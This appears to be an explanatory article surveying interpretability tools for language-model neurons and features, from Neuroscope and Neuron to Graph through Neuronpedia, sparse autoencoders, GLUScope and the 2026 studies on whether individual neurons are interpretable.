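The public version of HeadVis takes more setup than CircuitsVis. Its display reads files from disk, but users have to write the code that runs their model over a dataset. Anthropic supplies outlines of this code and suggests having Claude complete them. To type in a new sentence, which is how the researchers discovered the mismatched cities, users must also finish the server code. Anthropic does not maintain the code.

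Since 9 June 2026, most users have not needed to do this work. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced ready-made pages on Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Their example is an induction head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small model with 192 heads. They found the head by sorting the heads by induction score. On a text that repeats the beetle name "Glenea anticepunctata", orange lines run from each piece of the name to the token that followed its previous occurrence. Grey lines show which later tokens attend to each piece. Each head has its own web address, as Neuroscope's neurons do, and users can download the data.

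Lin and Chanin generated all of these pages from one collection, a version of the Pile. Some of the models, such as Gemma 3 27B-IT, were trained further to follow instructions, and a head that matters mainly in conversations may look unremarkable on the Pile. A researcher studying such a head would still benefit from writing a few conversations and drawing its patterns in CircuitsVis.

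## What did researchers build on Neuroscope, and what has taken its place?

Neuronpedia had pages for neurons long before it had pages for attention heads, and some of the data on the neuron pages came from Neuroscope. A little earlier, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had reused Neuroscope's lists so that people would not have to read them one by one. The paper studied a six-layer SoLU model with 18,432 neurons. Elhage and colleagues' evaluators typically spent one to two minutes on each neuron. At that rate, one person would need 300 to 600 hours to go through the whole model, and would end up with thousands of unchecked guesses.

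### Turning examples into graphs

Neuron to Graph is a program that takes a neuron's passages from Neuroscope and works out which tokens matter to the neuron's activation. It finds the token with the highest activation, called the pivot, and removes all the others. It then puts the preceding tokens back one at a time until the pivot's activation reaches half its original value. Suppose the pivot is "except", with an activation of 8 in the full passage. Its activation is 1 on its own and 5 after "everyone", so the program keeps "everyone except" and discards the rest.

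Next, the program replaces each remaining context token with a meaningless padding token and records the share of the activation lost. If replacing "everyone" lowers the activation from 5 to 1, its importance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, then suggests other tokens that would fit in the same place. The program tries each suggestion and keeps those that give at least half the activation of the shortened text. In the example, it would keep "nobody except" with an activation of 4 and drop "price except" with an activation of 1.

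The program merges the surviving texts into a graph. Each path runs backwards from an activating token through the context required for the activation, with blanks for tokens that could be anything. The graph can also predict activations on new text. It returns the activation stored at the end of a matching path, or zero if no path matches.

Foote and colleagues built each neuron's graph from ten of its twenty Neuroscope passages, chosen at random, and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its recorded maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, recall is the share of actual firings that the graph predicted, and F1 combines the two. They compared the graphs with two simple lookup tables, one that uses no context and one that requires the five preceding tokens to match.

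| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer | F1, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Token alone | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Token and the five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The graphs had the best F1 in all six layers, but they got worse with depth. Later neurons tend to need more context and to respond to ideas that many different words can express, and ten passages include too few of those contexts and words. One neuron in the fifth layer needed both the phrase "category: reptiles" and, at a varying distance before it, the token "idae", as in "Gekkonidae". The test passages came from each neuron's top twenty, so the score of 0.68 only measures how well a graph predicts other very strong examples.

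A more lasting benefit may be that a program can search the graphs. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs with the same token in both the context and the activating position, and found a neuron that responds to unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence. Someone reading its passages for a common topic would probably have given up. Another neuron's graph had three unconnected pieces, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase, which made it clear that the neuron was polysemantic.

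They also compared every pair of neurons, about 170 million in all, and found 60 pairs whose graphs overlapped by more than 90% in both context and activating tokens. A neuron in the second layer and one in the fifth had identical graphs. Superposition might explain this, since it spreads features over several neurons. Dropout might also explain it, since switching off neurons at random during training encourages redundancy. They did not test either explanation.

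Building all the graphs took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor, or nine seconds per neuron. This was possible because Neuroscope had already done the computationally heavy part, searching through billions of tokens.

### DeepDecipher and the word "apple"

DeepDecipher brought these results together in late 2023. It gives each neuron one page with Neuroscope's passages, the graphs and GPT-4's explanations, where they exist. It also has an API, which lets other programs fetch the data in a standard format, whereas Neuroscope offers only web pages.

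A visitor can also search the graphs for a token. When Garde and colleagues searched the six-layer SoLU model for "apple", they found eight neurons. Five responded to the company, two to the fruit, and one was ambiguous. The same search on Neuroscope's raw passages would have returned many irrelevant neurons, because a passage of 1,024 tokens contains hundreds of words unrelated to the neuron.

Their other searches are harder to interpret. Seven neurons responded to "hello" and none to "hola", which they attributed to the training data being filtered for English. But the same model has the neuron with the Dutch and Swedish phrases, so some foreign text evidently got through. A search for one token also misses any word that the model splits into pieces. They took the counts for "love" (20), "happy" (9), "sad" (5), "hate" (3) and "morose" (0) as a sign of how finely the model distinguishes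 emotions, but the counts may partly reflect how common the words are.

DeepDecipher had the passages for every model on Neuroscope, but at publication it had graphs for only this one. Garde and colleagues had done little usability testing. *Interactive Layerscope*, a smaller project, reused the code of Nanda's interactive notebook, not the website's data.

### Neuronpedia, first a game

The GPT-4 explanations came from a project OpenAI published in 2023. GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron and writes a short description, such as "references to movies, characters, and entertainment". It then predicts the neuron's activations from that description, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. A sentence is easier to read than a graph, but Foote and colleagues pointed out that it is harder for a program to search or compare.

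Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, combined OpenAI's data and code with Neuroscope's data to create Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. It began as a reference site for GPT-2 Small's neurons and soon became a game. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron and wrote explanations of it, which a language model scored. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) says the hope was to use the answers to train models that could explain neurons accurately. The game grew into a pixel-art role-playing game with leaderboards and an item shop, and collected more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

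However, the score was an unreliable measure of an explanation's quality. Lin gave the example of a neuron whose top texts contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation is "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" would often score higher because the scoring model tended to ignore context. A player could therefore beat GPT-4 without understanding the neuron.

Nanda complimented Lin on the site but called polysemantic neurons a "pretty insurmountable problem" for it. He did not think they made the idea unworkable, and suggested adding a button for players to report that a neuron looked polysemantic. Without that button, the game encouraged players to find a single neat explanation even when there might not be one.

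### The turn to sparse autoencoders

In early 2024 Lin closed the game. He rebuilt Neuronpedia as a tool for researchers, with sparse autoencoder features in place of neurons. Joseph Bloom, who trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, gave him direction.

An autoencoder first computes a strength f_i for each feature in its dictionary from the model's activations x, setting negative results to zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d_i, each of length one. In the basic version, leaving out constant terms, training tries to minimise

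‖x − Σ_i f_i d_i‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first part penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, so each feature can be more specific.

In the earlier example of superposition, activations of (3, 3) could come from A = (2, 1) plus B = (1, 2), or from three times C = (1, 1). Both solutions reproduce the activations exactly. The strengths add up to about 4.47 for A and B and 4.24 for C, so an autoencoder that had learned all three directions would tend to use C. If A and B had actually produced the activations, the autoencoder's page for C would contain a misleading example. Sparse autoencoders can untangle many polysemantic neurons, but they rely on the assumption that the simplest combination is the right one.

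A feature's page on Neuronpedia still starts with top-activating texts, much as on Neuroscope. But visitors can also type a new sentence and immediately see whether the feature responds, which on Neuroscope required loading the model themselves. In an early demonstration, a feature that seemed to concern Star Wars responded to a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. Visitors can also search for features by meaning, or enter a text and find the features that respond to it most strongly. They can steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. This tests how the feature affects the output, which is very hard to learn from a list of texts.

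Neuronpedia's written explanations are generated automatically, and their quality varies. The small model GPT-4o-mini described feature 26,336 in the first layer of Pythia-70M as "references to monkeys and other primates", and the feature's page lists no score for this description. The examples on the page come from 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. Neuroscope searched nearly 500 times as much text for its models trained on the Pile.

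Lin made Neuronpedia open source on 31 March 2025. By then it held more than four terabytes of public data, including more than 60 million features and similar items from 11 models, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. Researchers had depended on Lin's team to build what each new collaboration needed, but now they could run a private copy with their own models. Lin saw poor documentation as the main risk to the release.

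### Doubts about features, and a tool for gated neurons

Meanwhile, some researchers had begun to question how much autoencoders improved on simpler methods. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) cites several critical studies, including two from 2025 that Nanda co-authored. In one, he and his co-authors examine whether sparse autoencoders are useful for probing, which means detecting a property from a model's activations. In the other, they argue that sparse autoencoders "do not find canonical units of analysis", in the words of the title.

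The second criticism matters for anyone browsing features, because different autoencoders can divide the same layer into different features, whereas a trained model has one fixed set of neurons. Neuronpedia hosts several collections of features for GPT-2 Small alone, so a reader who finds a feature there can't assume that another autoencoder would have learned it too.

Gerstner and Schütze returned to neurons. They name Neuroscope as their main inspiration and still linked to it in February 2026. But they note that it offers little beyond the top activations and that nobody updates it with newer models. Rerunning the old code would not be enough to add those models, because their neurons work differently.

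Most of the models on Neuroscope give each neuron one input vector. Newer families such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma use gated neurons, which have two:

activation = Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r)

r is the residual stream, and Swish is a curve much like GELU (Gemma uses GELU itself). The neuron multiplies two signals, each of which can be positive or negative. The table gives the result for gate signals of 2 and −2 and second signals of 3 and −3, alongside what Gerstner and Schütze found for neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B.

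| Gate signal | Second signal | Activation in the example | Strongest texts for neuron 9634 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | No obvious pattern |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | Next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | No obvious pattern |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | Next word is often "again", or could be |

A positive activation can come from two positive signals or two negative ones. But Swish never falls below about −0.28, so two negative signals usually give a small result, and a list of the highest activations tends to contain cases where both signals are positive. For neuron 9634, the highest activation was 3.48 from two positive signals and 1.58 from two negative ones. A page in Neuroscope's style would have shown texts with no obvious pattern and missed the interpretable ones.

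The weights explain what happens in those texts. The neuron's two input vectors point away from the direction for "again", and its output vector points towards it. When the model already expects "again", as after "once", both signals are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron adds more of "again". The weights also suggested that the two signals would usually have the same sign. Statistics from real text were needed to show that 67.7% of the activations combined a positive gate with a negative second signal.

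GLUScope therefore keeps the top sixteen texts for each combination of signs and reports how often each combination occurs. It uses CircuitsVis to colour the tokens. It is smaller than Neuroscope, with data for one model on about 20 million tokens, and its website covers only a few selected neurons. Users can generate a page for any other neuron in about a minute.

### Neurons return to Neuronpedia

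In February, Gerstner and Schütze wrote that Neuronpedia was not directly designed for exploring neurons. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna added the neurons of one unusual model, trained so that most of its weights are zero (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, an average of about 950,000 per model, or 26 times as many as GPT-2 Small has. The announcement also lists 1.3 million community explanations, which would cover about 15% of the neurons if each described a different one.

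The same post introduced *ICA Lens*, a toolkit for finding directions with unusually selective activity. Both additions let researchers study a model without first training an autoencoder on it.

They arrived during a revival of interest in neurons. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. He had started OpenAI's explanation project, which found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function.

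The two figures come from different models and different measures, so the gap between them does not show how much neurons have improved. Counting poles also means that a neuron with one function on each side counts as two clean ones. Cammarata has an explanation for why some neurons seem messy. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy" during training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On a page of top examples, its texts could look unrelated to anyone who had not seen how it changed during training.

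His colleagues at the company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, another model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because few random texts will resemble the description even loosely.

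Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. This supports studying strong activations, but gives little support to relying on a list of twenty, because the top 3% would be 60 million tokens per neuron in Neuroscope's sample from the Pile.

The sparsity result also varies between models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Goodfire reported. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold over the same range, so explaining one prediction of the largest model would mean reading about many more neurons.

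Another line of work looks at what a neuron adds to the output, not just at what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for both a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

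Researchers still use top-activating texts. For the safety experiments in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons. The selection drew on each neuron's top passages, its automatic description and a readout of what it adds to the output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
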